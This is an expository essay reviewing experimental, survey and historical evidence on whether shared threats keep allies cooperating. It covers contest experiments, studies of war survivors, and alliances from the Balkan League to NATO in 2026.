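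### Does the prize make the quarrel inevitable?

One could object that these experiments create the quarrel they observe, because the researchers give two people a prize and invite them to compete for it. The objection is strong against *Brothers in arms*, where the rules left some victors no way to avoid a fight. Allies who drive off an enemy and have nothing to divide afterwards might have no such quarrel.

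It is weaker against the second experiment. The prize and the temptation to take all of it were the same, but most allies settled when they could split it equally, so having something to fight over was not enough to make most of them fight. About a quarter of the alliances still fought without any of the usual reasons for war. The allies were equally strong, neither was gaining power over the other, neither could win by striking first, and both had an easy alternative worth far more than fighting.

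Real victors may find it harder to reach the settlement that these players could accept. The experimenters proposed the shares and enforced them if both players agreed, so nobody had to bargain over the terms or worry that the other side would go back on its word. The players also all wanted money, which is easy to halve. Allies with different values may disagree about how to govern a territory or use a new technology, and may not think a halfway position is worth half of what they wanted. But real allies may have a stronger reason to settle, because they know they could lose much more than the tokens these players risked in a fight that ended within minutes.

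The players did not choose their allies either. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let people decide whether to form an alliance and found that weakly motivated players wanted to join so that they could free-ride on strongly motivated ones, who preferred to compete alone. But they also found evidence that people worked harder in an alliance they had chosen to form. Voluntary allies might also share more peacefully after a victory, though an ally who joined to free-ride could provoke the resentment that unequal contributions caused in Munich.

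### Cooperation after a conflict between groups

After some conflicts, the losing side survives and the former enemies could gain by working together. *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (Beekman, Cheung and Levely, 2014) studied this situation in an experiment with 300 participants in Prague. The experiment shows how people behave after a contest, both towards members of their own group and towards the group they fought.

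The participants played in groups of three. Most first played ten rounds of a contest in which two groups competed for a prize that the winning group shared equally. Each member proposed how much effort to put in, and all three had to put in the middle amount, so nobody could free-ride. The average proposal was about twice what theory predicts for players who care only about money.

They then played ten rounds of another game. In each round, every player received 100 units to divide among three accounts. Players kept what they put in a private account. Each unit in the group account returned half a unit to every member of the player's own group. Each unit in a joint account returned a third of a unit to all six members of two groups in the low-return version, and half a unit in the high-return version. In both versions, a selfish player would keep everything, but the six players together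 would earn the most by putting everything into the joint account.

Some groups played this second game with the group they had just fought, and others with a group that had fought someone else. A third set played it before any conflict. The table gives the average number of units players put into each account.

| History of the two groups | Joint return | Private account | Group account | Joint account |
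|---|---|---|---|---|
| No previous conflict | Low | 59.2 | 7.7 | 33.2 |
| Each had fought a different group | Low | 48.3 | 10.1 | 41.6 |
| They had fought each other | Low | 46.4 | 15.0 | 38.6 |
| Each had fought a different group | High | 36.1 | 5.4 | 58.5 |
| They had fought each other | High | 48.0 | 7.5 | 44.5 |

In the low-return version, players who faced their former opponents put about twice as much into the group account as players with no history of conflict, a statistically significant difference. If the contest had created solidarity that no longer depended on the enemy, contributions should also have risen clearly among groups that moved on to a new partner. Those groups averaged 10.1 units, compared with 7.7 for players with no history of conflict, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Beekman and colleagues suggest that the presence of an old opponent may keep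 feelings of group loyalty active. Alternatively, players may have used the group account to keep money away from people they had fought.

Even the significant increase may not be due entirely to conflict. Players who had been through a contest had also worked with the same two people for ten rounds, while those without a history of conflict had only just met. A group that had first completed a peaceful task together would have been a better comparison.

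Past conflict reduced cooperation most clearly when cooperation offered the highest return. In the high-return version, players put 44.5 units into the joint account if they had fought the other group and 58.5 if they had fought a different one. This difference was significant at the 5% level in one statistical test and narrowly missed significance in another. Average earnings were 192.7 units with a former enemy and 219.6 with a new group, out of a possible 300. Most of the shortfall in joint contributions went into private accounts, so players seem to have been more reluctant to help former opponents than eager to favour their own group.

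Former opponents also responded less to the benefits of working together. Raising the joint return increased contributions by 16.9 units when the groups had not fought each other, but by only 5.9 units, which was not statistically significant, when they had. This suggests that the prospect of mutual gain may not be enough to overcome a history of conflict.

Fighting each other reduced players' later cooperation compared with fighting someone else, but former enemies still cooperated a good deal. In the low-return version, they put 38.6 units into the joint account, slightly less than the 41.6 from players who had fought someone else and no less than the 33.2 from those who had never fought.

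An experiment by Nir Halevy, Ori Weisel and Gary Bornstein (2012) suggests that much of the harm people do to a rival group does not come from a wish to hurt it. As Beekman and colleagues describe it, participants could at first help their own group only by also harming the other, and they did so at high rates. After a set number of rounds, some of them gained a way to help their own group without harming anyone, and they preferred it even after the earlier conflict. Sheremeta takes a similar view in his review, noting that most studies find generosity towards fellow members but that hostility towards outsiders is less common.

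If hostility depends largely on the available choices, allies who turn on each other after a victory might stop once they can pursue their interests separately. But people may also come to enjoy fighting as a group. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) gave pairs and single players a choice between starting a contest and taking a fixed payment slightly larger than their expected gain from fighting. Pair members split the effort and any winnings equally, so playing in a pair did not change what an individual could expect to earn. Players in pairs still chose to fight more often than single players. The tendency was strongest in pairs that had chosen to stay together, and in pairs that faced a lone opponent.

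Ke, Morath and Seelos attribute this partly to the satisfaction of fighting alongside someone and partly to players overestimating their strength when two of them face one opponent. Taking the payment ended the round, so players who wanted to do something together had to fight. Partners who choose to stay together after beating their first enemy may therefore be more willing to fight another, even when peace would leave them both better off.

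## Studies of people who lived through war

War kills people's relatives and destroys their homes, so it might leave much stronger habits of cooperation, or of hostility, than laboratory games, in which players risk a few euros and the conflict ends with the session. Since the mid-2000s, economists and political scientists have surveyed survivors and invited them to play games for money, often years after the fighting stopped.

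### Cooperation among survivors

One of the first such studies came from Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians and temporarily displaced nearly half the population. Bellows and Miguel analysed surveys of more than 10,000 households, conducted three to five years after the war. People whose households had directly experienced the violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote.

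*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the data from 16 papers on people who lived through war. The papers covered Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Nepal, Georgia, Israel and Tajikistan, and one compared people within each of 35 countries. Participants answered questions about local group membership, community leadership, trust, voting and interest in politics, or played games that measured generosity, trust and willingness to contribute to a common fund.

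People who had experienced war violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on a combined index of cooperation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect was larger in the games, at about 0.18 standard deviations, while trust and voting hardly changed.

Most of the studies took place between six months and 13 years after the violence, and the effect showed no sign of declining over that period. The estimates rose by about 0.01 standard deviations for each year since the war, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. This supports the idea that cooperation lasts, but the evidence comes from comparing different wars after different lengths of time, not from following the same people over the years.

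### Neighbours and outsiders

The extra cooperation went mainly to people's own group. In the games, experience of violence raised cooperative behaviour towards the in-group by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. The increase towards outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, and it was based on only four estimates.

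In one of the Sierra Leone experiments, run eight years after the war, victims were 23 percentage points less likely than other participants to behave selfishly towards someone from their own village. They treated people from a distant village no better than other participants did. In another experiment there, young street footballers who had experienced more intense violence gave more money to their teammates but not to their opponents, and were also more likely to get a yellow or red card during matches.

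In most of these wars, the attackers came from outside the community, but Tajikistan's civil war of 1992–1997 often set neighbours against each other, and its effects were different. Thirteen years later, Cassar, Grosjean and Whitt paired villagers at random for a trust game, so a player's partner might have belonged to the opposing side. People who had experienced violence trusted their partners less, especially in regions where the opposing groups lived side by side. But they also took part in more local groups, where they could presumably choose whom to associate with. The same war may therefore make people more active among their friends and less willing to trust neighbours from the opposing side.

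### Who was exposed, and who was left to ask

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to suffer violence, so victims may have differed from their neighbours before the war. Attackers may target leading families, and cooperative people may be more likely to join a village defence force and get hurt. The least cooperative people may also be more likely to leave and never return. Any of these would make war seem to increase cooperation even if it had no effect.

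To reduce the chance that prewar differences between people explained their results, Bellows and Miguel compared people within the same village and controlled for their wealth and political importance before the war. They also looked separately at people who had been too young to be community leaders. In northern Uganda, where a rebel group called the Lord's Resistance Army abducted tens of thousands of young people, Blattman started from a list of people who had lived there before the war, tracked down the survivors and tried to account for the dead. He also used the rebels' raiding patterns, which affected who was abducted for reasons largely unrelated to the victims' characters. About five years after their return, former abductees were more likely than others to vote and to lead in their communities, but no more likely to join social groups.

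Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not directly measure the effect of a shared threat. The rebels threatened whole villages, and the researchers compared the people who suffered most with those who suffered least, so the comparison cannot detect any effect the danger had on everyone equally. It mostly measures the effect of being harmed. Bauer and colleagues found a similar effect, if anything slightly larger, in a study of crime victims in 70 countries. Some of those victims may have been harmed by a rival group, but many presumably had no enemy in common with their neighbours.

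The same cancelling complicates the evidence on whether cooperation lasts. If enough people change at once, a whole community may develop more cooperative habits, and the victims will no longer stand out. These studies therefore cannot show whether a gap that closes over the years means that cooperation has spread to everyone or that the victims have gone back to behaving like everyone else.

### A much larger review

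Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, revisited the question with data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. The 22 outcomes included hostility towards the wartime enemy and loyalty to one's own side, which the earlier review had not covered separately. The table gives the main results in standard deviations. The last column includes only experimental and quasi-experimental studies, which typically rely on an event or rule outside people's control to determine who experienced the violence. "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5% level.

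| Outcome | All studies | Stronger designs only |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Political participation | 0.06 | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| Altruism | 0.05 (n.s.) | Below zero (n.s.) |
| Trust in people generally | About 0 (n.s.) | About 0 (n.s.) |
| Antagonism towards the wartime enemy | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Seeing the enemy as a threat | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Favouring one's own group over the enemy | 0.06 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
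| Identifying with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trust in one's own group | 0.05 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Voting for one's own group | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Barceló's effect sizes are not directly comparable with those in the 2016 review by Bauer and colleagues. Bauer and colleagues compared people who had experienced violence with people who had not, while Barceló standardised the amount of violence as well as the outcome.

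Both reviews find that survivors take part in more groups and that their trust in people in general does not increase. They differ on altruism. Increased altruism was the strongest result in the 2016 review, where the evidence for it came mostly from games. In the other review, which covers more evidence, the increase is not quite statistically significant, and it disappears in the studies with stronger designs.

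Even the increase in group participation is uncertain. Barceló found larger effects when people reported their own experience of violence than when researchers used records, perhaps because people who are active in their communities remember or report more violence. The increase was also no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect on hostility towards the enemy held up in both checks.

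Bauer and colleagues had found no sign that victims treated outsiders worse. The two reviews may differ partly because they looked at different outsiders. Bauer and colleagues looked at people from other ethnic groups or other parts of the country, who had not necessarily fought against the victims. Barceló looked separately at the groups people had fought, and also found little evidence that hostility spread to groups with no part in the war.

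An ally with different values usually belongs to a separate group that fought on the same side, and none of Barceló's 22 outcomes covers such a group specifically. The closest evidence is probably from the games, where experience of violence made almost no difference to how people treated outsiders. If the same is true of allies, a shared war adds little goodwill towards them, but it doesn't necessarily create hostility either.

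Barceló also found little evidence that the hostility weakened with time. Half of the studies measured attitudes more than 11 years after the violence, but only about a quarter measured them after more than 20 years, so the evidence about later generations is thinner. The sample of wars is also uneven, because researchers give a great deal of attention to Colombia, Israel, Uganda, Bosnia and Ukraine, and little to the civil wars in Angola and Somalia for their size.

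### Turkish conscripts

Conscription in Turkey comes closer to an experiment. According to Cesur and Kibris's *Subjecting the Average Joe to War Theatre Triggers Intimate Partner Violence*, the army drafted about 90% of young men for 15 to 18 months and decided where each would serve. Between 1984 and 2011, it sent nearly a quarter of them to the south-east, where it was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party insurgency. Researchers can therefore compare men who served there with men who served elsewhere, with little worry that the more cooperative men had chosen to go or that the fighting had also reached their homes.

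For *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, Kibris and Cesur (2022) surveyed former conscripts. They found little evidence that men exposed to armed conflict were more active in social or political life. But the exposed men were more opposed to settling conflicts peacefully, more hostile to minorities and more right-wing.

This may help explain why survivors elsewhere cooperate more. A family that has lost its house and animals depends more on its neighbours, and a village that still fears attack has a reason to organise patrols. The Turkish veterans went home to places the war had not damaged, so neither applied to them. Kibris and Cesur conclude that experience of violence does not make people more cooperative unless something else increases their need for each other. The young Ugandans who became more active had also fought, but they returned to communities in the war zone.

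On this account, people keep cooperating after a war because they still need to, and their cooperation would fade as they rebuilt their savings and felt safe again, even if that took many years. The Turkish study cannot prove this for other countries, since conscripts and civilians experience war differently. Bauer and colleagues found larger effects among civilians than among combatants. Because all the men in the Turkish comparison had been soldiers, the study also cannot measure any solidarity that military service itself creates.

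In *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler used a natural experiment and real donations to measure how exposure to war affects generosity towards different groups. Exposure reduced donations to outsiders but did not change donations to the in-group, which they attribute to traumatic experiences of war. In the games covered by the 2016 review, exposure to war also increased favouritism towards the in-group, but it did so by making people more generous to their own group, with no change towards outsiders.

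### Before, during and after one war

To test directly whether cooperation fades after a threat, researchers need measurements from before, during and after it. They rarely have all three, but Ayelet Gneezy and Daniel Fessler got them by chance. Gneezy had run experiments at a retirement community in Tel Aviv, intending to repeat them after a terrorist attack. About nine months later, in 2006, a 34-day war broke out between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Gneezy repeated the experiments during the war and again a year after it, with new volunteers.

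In the first game, one player proposed how to divide a sum of money, and the other could accept or reject it. If the second player rejected the offer, both got nothing, so rejecting a low offer meant giving up money to punish the proposer. In the second game, a player could send some or all of $50 to a partner, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. The table gives the figures from Live Science's *War's Cost*, which combines the two peacetime periods.

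| Behaviour | Nine months before and one year after | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| Players who rejected a 30–70 split | About 12% | 40% |
| How partners responded to trust | Returned a similar proportion whatever they received | Returned about 25% after a transfer of a few dollars, and 150% of the original sum after a transfer of all $50 |

Under threat, people were much more willing to give up money to punish meanness and reward generosity. This is close to what Hugh-Jones and Zultan's model of group reputation predicts, since its players become more sensitive to whether others are helping. A year after the war, behaviour had returned to about its earlier level. There was no measurement in between, so the effect might have faded within weeks or lasted for months.

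The evidence is thin, however. Bauer and colleagues report a sample of 50 people, so a few players could account for much of the change. They also point out that the study cannot separate the war's effects from those of anything else that happened at the same time, although a gradual trend would not explain why behaviour returned to its earlier level. Fessler was unsure whether the war had made people more cooperative or just stricter about rules in general.

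The Israeli experiment measured how a whole community responded to danger, while the studies of survivors compared people who had suffered more with people who had suffered less. This difference may explain why the experiment's result seems to conflict with the finding that survivors cooperate more for years. Age may matter too. According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, war had a lasting effect on fairness towards the in-group in Georgia and Sierra Leone mainly among people who experienced it between the ages of about 7 and 20. Retired people may respond to a threat while it lasts and then return to their old habits, whereas children who grow up during a war may have no settled habits to return to.

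### Threats and partisan division

Rival political parties share a country but disagree about how to run it, so their response to a foreign threat is a better test of cooperation between groups with different values. According to a popular theory, the Soviet threat kept American politicians united, and they have quarrelled more since the Soviet Union collapsed. This is hard to test using the United States alone, because American politics changed in many other ways at about the same time. Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* looks for the effect in three other places.

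Myrick first examined speeches in Congress to see how the parties responded to 71 security crises that 30 countries had triggered for the United States between 1873 and 2015. Myrick trained a program to guess a speaker's party from the words they used about each country. The closer its accuracy was to chance, the more alike the parties sounded. Crises had only a small and inconsistent effect on accuracy. Before 1940 the parties sounded more alike during a crisis, but in recent decades they have, if anything, sounded slightly less alike.

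Myrick then used 1,457 opinion polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap in the president's popularity between supporters of the president's party and supporters of the other party. During a crisis the gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of the effect had gone and the rest was no longer statistically significant. The effect lasted somewhat longer when a crisis led to military violence. In election years the gap widened by two to four times as much as it narrowed during crises.

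These polls provide the clearest evidence of a brief rally between groups with different aims, but they measure approval of a president, not cooperation. An opposition supporter may approve of how the president handles an attack without becoming more willing to compromise on taxes. Approval does closely track how warmly people feel about the two parties, so it reflects more than views on foreign policy.

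The third study was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in 2019. Most of them read a report about the danger from China, attributed either to "nonpartisan experts" or to the Trump administration. When it was attributed to experts, Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about how threatening China was, with a gap about a third as large as among people who had read nothing. When it was attributed to the administration, Republicans became more worried but Democrats did not, and the gap was twice as large as among people who had read nothing.

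Neither version made people significantly warmer towards the other party. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants who had read no report rated their own party about 53 points above the other. The report reduced this difference by only one to three points, even when it described China as a threat to American values. People with different aims can agree that a danger is real without liking each other more, and if one side announces the danger, they may not even agree that it is real.

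*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, a later experiment about China, also found no measurable change in hostility between the parties, but it disputes the idea that foreign threats make partisan division worse. So there is stronger evidence that threats do little to reconcile the parties than that they drive them apart.

Unity can disappear quickly even after a serious threat, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The parties came together at first, but within two years the division in both congressional speech and presidential approval was greater than at any earlier time in Myrick's data. The terrorist threat remained, but the parties now disagreed about how to respond to it, most of all over the war in Iraq.

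The United States may be an unusually hard case for the theory because it is large, powerful and far from its main adversaries. Myrick suggests that threats may do more to unite people in small states that have dangerous neighbours, and cites Sekulic's argument that the end of the Soviet threat helped cause the break-up of Yugoslavia. If Sekulic is right, fear of the Soviet Union helped hold Yugoslavia together for decades but did not give its peoples enough reason to stay together once the threat had ended.

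## Wartime alliances that broke up and alliances that survived

Governments that distrust each other often ally against a common enemy, and their treaties and battles show roughly when they stopped cooperating. The members of the Balkan League went to war with each other a month after making peace with the Ottoman Empire. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists stopped working together while Japan still occupied much of their country. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together and were open adversaries within about two years. But the powers that defeated Napoleon kept meeting for years, and NATO has outlived the Soviet Union by almost 35 years.

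These alliances differed in how much their members' aims conflicted, whether any member could have managed alone, and what they had agreed would happen after the war.

### The Balkan League

In 1912, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro allied through a series of treaties against the Ottoman Empire, which still controlled much of south-eastern Europe. All four were Orthodox kingdoms that wanted the Ottomans out, but their claims to the land overlapped, especially in Macedonia. They planned to attack the empire as much to gain territory as to remove a threat. None of them could safely fight it alone. Greece had lost a war against it in 1897, and even Bulgaria, which fielded more soldiers than the other three together, had an army only about as large as the Ottoman one.

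Serbia and Bulgaria planned for victory in a secret annex to their treaty of March 1912, which promised Bulgaria the south-eastern part of Macedonia and left a disputed zone in the north-west for the Russian tsar to divide. Bulgaria's treaty with Greece, signed in May, did not divide any territory.

By late 1912, Serbian and Greek troops had occupied most of Macedonia, including its largest city, Thessaloniki, while the Bulgarian army was fighting mainly in Thrace, further east. The great powers insisted on creating an Albanian state, which deprived Serbia of the Adriatic coast it had expected, so Serbia demanded more of Macedonia than the annex allowed. Bulgaria had done the most fighting, with about 14,000 men killed in the war compared with about 5,000 each for Serbia and Greece, but it held little of the land it most wanted. In the Munich experiments, too, players who had contributed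 more than their partners were more likely to fight over the prize.

The Treaty of London ended the war on 30 May 1913. The Ottomans gave up nearly all their European territory, and the allies still had to divide it among themselves. Two days later, Greece and Serbia signed an alliance to defend their Macedonian gains against Bulgaria. The tsar was willing to arbitrate, but Bulgaria attacked both of its former allies on 29 June, before he could.

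The attack was less reckless than it looks in hindsight, because Bulgaria had about 500,000 men, while Serbia, Greece and Montenegro had about 480,000 between them. But Romania and the Ottoman Empire then joined the war against Bulgaria, which had to make peace at Bucharest on 10 August. Bulgaria kept only a small part of Macedonia, and the Ottomans regained eastern Thrace. About 9,000 Serbian soldiers were killed in this second war, compared with 5,000 in the war against the Ottomans. A year later, Bulgaria signed an alliance with the Ottoman Empire.

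The allies had an agreement about the spoils and an arbitrator, but nobody had both the power and the will to enforce a division. Greece and Serbia still had a reason to cooperate, since both feared Bulgaria, and their alliance remained in force until 1924. But Greece stayed neutral when Bulgaria invaded Serbia in 1915.

### Nationalists and Communists in China

The Chinese Nationalists, led by Chiang Kai-shek, and the Communists, led by Mao Zedong, each meant to govern the whole country and had been fighting a civil war since 1927. In December 1936, two of Chiang's generals kidnapped him to make him stop that war and resist Japan, which had already occupied Manchuria. After Japan began a full-scale invasion in July 1937, the Communists formally put their armies under the Nationalist government's command but kept control of them in practice. The arrangement worked more like a non-aggression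 pact than a military alliance. Neither party could have driven Japan out alone, and they never settled who would rule if Japan lost.

Both the Chinese Nationalists and the Communists held forces back for the war they expected to fight against each other after Japan's defeat. The Nationalists fought most of the large battles against Japan, but after the Japanese advance slowed in late 1938, Chiang Kai-shek also used several hundred thousand soldiers to blockade the Communists' main base in the north-west. The Communists launched one large offensive in 1940, then mostly avoided big battles and recruited behind Japanese lines. Their New Fourth Army grew from about 10,000 men in 1937 to more than 290,000 in 1947. Once the United States entered the war in December 1941, both parties could expect the Americans to defeat Japan, which gave them another reason to save their soldiers.

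By then the Nationalists and Communists had fought each other. In late 1940 the Nationalist government ordered Communist forces in central China to move north, out of areas where both parties sought control. Between 7 and 13 January 1941, a Nationalist force of about 80,000 attacked some 9,000 soldiers of the Communist New Fourth Army in Anhui province. The Communists lost about 7,000 of these soldiers, including prisoners and missing.

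Substantive cooperation ended there, more than four years before Japan surrendered. This is strong evidence against the claim that a shared threat sustains cooperation for as long as the danger lasts. The threat still had some effect, because neither party returned to all-out civil war until Japan had lost.

On 10 October 1945, after weeks of talks between Chiang and Mao, the two parties published an agreement in favour of peace and political reform. It did not settle who would control the Communists' armies and the regions they governed. Whichever party gave up its army first would have had to trust the other afterwards, which is a severe form of the commitment problem. The American general George Marshall negotiated a ceasefire in January 1946, but full-scale war had resumed by mid-year. The Communists controlled almost all of mainland China by the end of 1949.

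### Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain and later the United States allied with a government whose political system they opposed. In the week of the invasion, Senator Harry Truman suggested that the United States help whichever side was losing, so that the Germans and Soviets would kill as many of each other as possible. Actual policy was friendlier. Britain and the Soviet Union promised in July 1941 not to make a separate peace, and in May 1942 they signed a twenty-year alliance. None of the three powers could easily have beaten Germany alone. The Soviet army faced most of the German army, and American industry supplied both Britain and the Soviet Union.

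Their main wartime quarrel was about who should do the fighting. Stalin wanted a second front, meaning a British and American landing in western Europe that would draw German divisions away from the east. In June 1942 the American and Soviet governments announced that they had reached a full understanding on the urgency of opening one that year, although the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had told the Soviet foreign minister in writing that he could promise nothing. The western allies landed in North Africa that November and in Italy in 1943. At a conference in Tehran late that year, they committed to landing in France in May 1944, and they landed there on 6 June.

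The western commanders had military reasons to delay invading France, including a shortage of landing craft. But they would also have delayed if they had wanted Germany and the Soviet Union to exhaust each other, so Stalin could not easily tell whether they were acting in good faith.

The three governments planned the aftermath more thoroughly than the Balkan or Chinese allies had. At Yalta in February 1945 they confirmed the zones each would occupy in Germany and agreed that Poland would have free elections. Each power had its own army in its zone, so the division held. But the Soviet army also occupied Poland, and the promise of free elections there failed because the western allies could not enforce it without risking another war.

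Relations were worsening over Poland even before Germany surrendered in May 1945. The political scientist Mearsheimer (1990) observed in *Back to the Future* that the United States and the Soviet Union both worked hard to undermine each other's position in Europe in the early years of the Cold War. In March 1947 Truman, now president, asked Congress for aid to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. The Soviet Union blockaded the western part of Berlin in June 1948. In 1955, after West Germany joined NATO, the Soviet government cancelled its twenty-year treaty with Britain, seven years early.

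The former allies never went to war with each other, though avoiding war is not the same as continuing to cooperate. Mearsheimer attributed the absence of war to nuclear weapons and to the roughly equal division of military power in Europe between two sides.

Britain and the United States continued to cooperate after the Second World War, while their alliance with the Soviet Union against the same enemy broke up. One explanation is that both were democracies. But Mearsheimer pointed out that a common threat explains their friendship equally well, since both faced Germany in the first half of the twentieth century and the Soviet Union after that.

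### The coalition against Napoleon

Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain had each fought France, and the continental powers had repeatedly lost. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, all four agreed to field 150,000 men each and to protect the peace against French aggression for twenty years after the war. They had not agreed on how to divide what they won.

The victors over Napoleon nearly went to war with each other over territory. At the Congress of Vienna, which opened in September 1814, Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted Saxony. Austria and Britain feared that both would become too strong, and on 3 January 1815 they signed a secret defensive treaty with France, the country all four had just defeated.

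The quarrel ended in February with a compromise. Russia got most of the Polish territory in dispute, and Prussia got about two-fifths of Saxony. Land was easy to divide, and France's willingness to join one side made a war riskier for the other. Napoleon did not return to Paris until 20 March, so his return cannot explain the compromise. It did give the four powers a reason to fight together again, and he lost at Waterloo in June.

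On 20 November 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a peace treaty that put an army of occupation in France and made it pay 700 million francs. The same day, they renewed their own alliance and agreed to hold regular meetings about their common interests and the peace of Europe. At the first meeting, in Aix-la-Chapelle in the autumn of 1818, they agreed to withdraw their troops and admitted France to their discussions. They also secretly renewed their alliance against France in case it became dangerous again.

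The meetings soon exposed a disagreement about the alliance's purpose. After revolutions broke out in southern Europe in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to suppress revolutions in other countries. Britain objected because it had joined the alliance to contain France, not to intervene in other countries' politics. The powers met again in 1820, 1821 and 1822, after which the regular congresses ended.

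Close cooperation therefore lasted about seven years after Waterloo, but by Mearsheimer's count Europe had no major war between 1815 and 1853. He noted that relations between the great powers had deteriorated badly by the end of that period. Britain and France then fought Russia in the Crimean War.

### NATO after the Soviet Union

The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in April 1949, mainly to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe. Soviet control of eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 without having fought a war with NATO.

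In 1990 Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet threat held NATO together, and that without it the United States would probably leave Europe and the alliance might disintegrate. He expected the western Europeans to then begin fearing each other again. While the Soviet Union threatened them all, each welcomed its partners' growing strength because it helped deter an attack. Without a common enemy, each would worry that a partner who gained more from cooperation might later use those gains against it. Mearsheimer concluded that the West should hope the Soviet Union would keep some of its forces in eastern Europe, much as a weaker ally may want the common enemy to survive.

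The United States cut its forces in Europe but did not leave, and NATO admitted countries that had once belonged to the Soviet bloc. In *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today?*, Mearsheimer (2010) acknowledged that the American departure he had predicted had not happened. He kept the rest of his theory and credited Europe's peace to the American presence. He argued that the United States acted as a night watchman because it would not tolerate a war between two NATO members. His prediction that rivalry would follow an American departure remains untested.

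Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, attributed NATO's survival to what its members had built during the Cold War. Governments tend to keep an existing organisation because running it takes less money and effort than creating a new one, but only if it is still useful. Whether it stays useful after the threat ends depends on its "assets", Wallander's term for its rules, norms and procedures. The table gives examples from NATO.

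| Purpose of the asset | Examples from the Cold War | What happened after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring the Soviet Union | Plans for nuclear escalation; large forces near the German border at high readiness | Members cut them sharply |
| Carrying out any joint task | A permanent council and staff; a joint military command; compatible equipment | Members used them in Bosnia and Kosovo |
| Managing mistrust among members | Multinational commands; joint defence planning; civilian control of armies | Members extended them to former enemies |

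Some of NATO's general assets were mundane procedures and standards. Under its "silence procedure", the secretary-general circulates a proposal that takes effect unless a member objects, and members are reluctant to be the one who objects. Armies from outside the alliance could join its exercises only after NATO shared its technical standards with them, because without those standards even the fuel nozzles would not fit. The structures for managing mistrust dated from the 1950s, when the allies needed West German soldiers but feared a rearmed Germany. West Germany joined in 1955 and agreed not to create a general staff, which in effect put its armed forces under the allied commander.

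Wallander named evidence that would contradict this explanation, such as NATO surviving by finding new uses for its anti-Soviet forces. Instead, the United States reduced its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO cut its shorter-range nuclear weapons by 80% and its command headquarters from 65 to 20. Meanwhile, NATO used its joint command for new missions.

Wallander's evidence about why this happened is weaker. It came largely from interviews with 15 American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation and may have overrated procedures they knew well. They agreed that NATO had survived the early 1990s through inertia and American leadership, before it had adapted much. The value of the existing command was one reason the Americans wanted to keep it. Even so, her theory explains NATO's later form better than its survival in the first years without an enemy.

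According to the Atlantic Council's *NATO a Permanent Alliance*, the political scientist Wallace Thies has argued that NATO differed from earlier alliances from the start because its founders did not design it only to meet one specific threat. NATO also survived serious quarrels, such as those over the British and French invasion of Suez in 1956 and France's withdrawal from the joint command in 1966. But the Soviet Union still threatened every member at the time, so these quarrels are poor evidence of how the alliance would cope without an enemy.

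### NATO in 2026

NATO went a little over two decades without a clear enemy in Europe until Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia then launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued in July, NATO's 32 members called Russia a long-term threat and declared an "ironclad commitment" to collective defence. On 1 December, Secretary-General Mark Rutte again described a Russian campaign of hostile actions (NATO, 2026).

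The return of the threat has not made the United States a more committed ally. In April, President Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO after other members failed to help the United States reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) reported that just before the July summit he repeated a threat to take Greenland from Denmark, another NATO member.

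The United States has also reduced its commitments. On 3 June, it signalled that in a crisis it would no longer supply an aircraft carrier, refuelling planes and dozens of fighter jets, among other equipment. *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans* (Cook, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to focus on threats elsewhere, notably from China. The United States intends to keep its nuclear weapons in Europe. By October it had suspended all aid to Ukraine, including early warnings of ballistic missiles, according to *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026).

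The allies describe the war differently. In late November, Trump and Rutte issued a joint statement about the importance of Russia not expanding the war. *Trump Adds Two Words That Change Meaning of NATO Statement* (King, 2026) reported that Trump's own version named "Russia and Ukraine" instead of Russia alone.

These disputes resemble cases where one ally needs the others less than they need it. Russia is a much smaller danger to the United States than to Poland or Estonia, so the United States can demand new terms, and the Europeans have mostly accepted them. NATO's European members and Canada spent over $139 billion more on core defence in 2025 than in 2024. European officers are taking over all three of the alliance's joint force commands, although Americans have held its top military post since 1951.

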